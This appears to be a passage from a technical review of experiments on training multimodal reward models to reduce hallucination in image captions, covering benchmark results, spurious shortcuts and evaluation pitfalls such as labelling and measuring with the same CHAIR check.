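The formula is an idealisation. It assumes that the scorer can give any caption any score, which a single layer of weights can't do, and it leaves out the comparisons between a caption and its altered copy. Still, the results of several experiments are consistent with it. When the rejected captions all came from other images, a reward model got 99% of its training pairs right but did worse on Multimodal RewardBench than a model without this training. A model can get such pairs right just by checking whether a caption's topic matches the image, and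 both horse captions pass that check.

Another experiment trained a scorer on pairs of captions for the same image, with a human-written caption as the chosen one and the policy's caption as the rejected one. The scorer was right on 36% of Multimodal RewardBench and picked captions with more hallucinations than a random choice would. It had learned to recognise human writing, which doesn't help when models wrote both answers.

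The two earlier scorers, one trained on edits that changed the CLIP score a lot and the other on edits that changed it little, differed by 6.4 points on hallucination but hardly at all on Multimodal RewardBench. A developer who looked only at Multimodal RewardBench would have missed the difference. The two groups of edits may differ in more than how visible the error is, because in 43% of all pairs the edit came after the part of the caption that CLIP can process.

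A scorer can learn to prefer answers of a certain length even when the edits used to train it preserve length. Seven eighths of the comparisons in each batch are between captions of different images, and those captions differ in length. This may be why the smallest scorer favoured short answers and the eight-billion-parameter one favoured long answers.

The researchers tested whether the scorer only detects signs of editing by changing captions in ways that kept them true. The smallest scorer preferred the original 51% of the time, close to the even split one would hope for. The eight-billion-parameter scorer preferred the original only 29% of the time, so it wasn't simply penalising edits, but its preference for the edited version is hard to explain.

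### Choosing among the policy's own captions

The scorers ranked a caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time. Captions sampled from a policy, however, differ from one another in many ways. When the eight-billion-parameter scorer chose among sixteen of them, about 40% of its choices mentioned an object that was not in the image, compared with 37% of the policy's ordinary captions. The best possible choices would have lowered this rate to about 8%.

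The scorers were more useful on hard questions about photographs. When an eight-billion-parameter policy gave sixteen answers to each question, the most common answer was right 66.8% of the time, and the answer to which the smallest scorer gave the highest score was right 77.6% of the time. But the answer to which the untrained two-billion-parameter network assigned the highest probability was right 76.0% of the time, and the difference from the scorer is within sampling error. On two standard sets of mathematics and college-level questions, choosing the most common answer did better by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

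Li and colleagues concluded that the training pairs should contain the policy's own errors, which requires a way to find them. They checked captions with CHAIR's object check and answers to questions against answer keys. They made 3,462 pairs from the policy's sampled answers, and about 30% of the pairs were captions.

The retrained scorer reduced hallucination by 5.1 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1), about a sixth of the possible improvement. Some of the training pairs came from captions the researchers also used for testing. When they kept one set of images out of training, the reduction on that set was 4.1 points (interval 1.1 to 6.9), which is a better guide to performance on new images.

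Accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%, but the detailed results are more mixed than the paper's summary, which gives the impression that every reward benchmark got worse. Accuracy on the reasoning part of Multimodal RewardBench 2 rose slightly, from 53.3% to 53.9%. A four-billion-parameter scorer trained first on altered captions and then on checked answers rose from 68.0% to 69.0% on VL-RewardBench, so learning from the policy's errors doesn't have to make a reward model worse at judging other models' answers.

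The larger problem is that CHAIR was used both to label the captions and to measure the result. A scorer that learned to score captions higher for mentioning fewer of CHAIR's 80 kinds of object would show the same gain, even if it were no better at checking captions against images. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest an independent test such as POPE.

They also trained the policy with DPO, using randomly ordered pairs as a control. Before training, 44.6% of its captions mentioned an object absent from the image. This fell to 41.4% with pairs labelled by the automatic checks and to 41.2% with randomly ordered pairs. Pairs chosen by a scorer lowered it to 39.0%, but also made the captions 7% shorter. A drop in hallucination after preference training is therefore weak evidence that the labels were right, unless the developer has also trained on random labels for comparison.

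### The assumptions that replace a judgment

A developer who reuses preference data from text answers assumes that the original labels are sound and that people value the same things in answers about images. The second assumption is doubtful when it comes to detail, because detail often improves a text answer but gives a description of a photograph more chances to be wrong. The developer also assumes that a small set of image comparisons can supply what the text data lacks, and a person or a program still has to judge those comparisons.

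Comparing a caption with an altered version gives a correct training pair only if the original is true and the edit makes it worse. Changing "small dog" to "large dog" may not make the caption worse if the dog is medium-sized, and changing a colour can correct a mistake in the original. A person can estimate how often this happens by reading a few hundred pairs. Checking whether the edits resemble the policy's own mistakes is harder, because those mistakes change as the policy improves. People have to look at the answers that the reward model selects to check this.

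Altering a fact in a caption also doesn't show which of two true answers a person would prefer. The 32-billion-parameter scorer did slightly worse than chance on general requests, the group in which MSRL's eight-billion-parameter model gained the most. Training on both text preferences and altered captions might therefore cover more than training on either alone, but neither team tested the combination.
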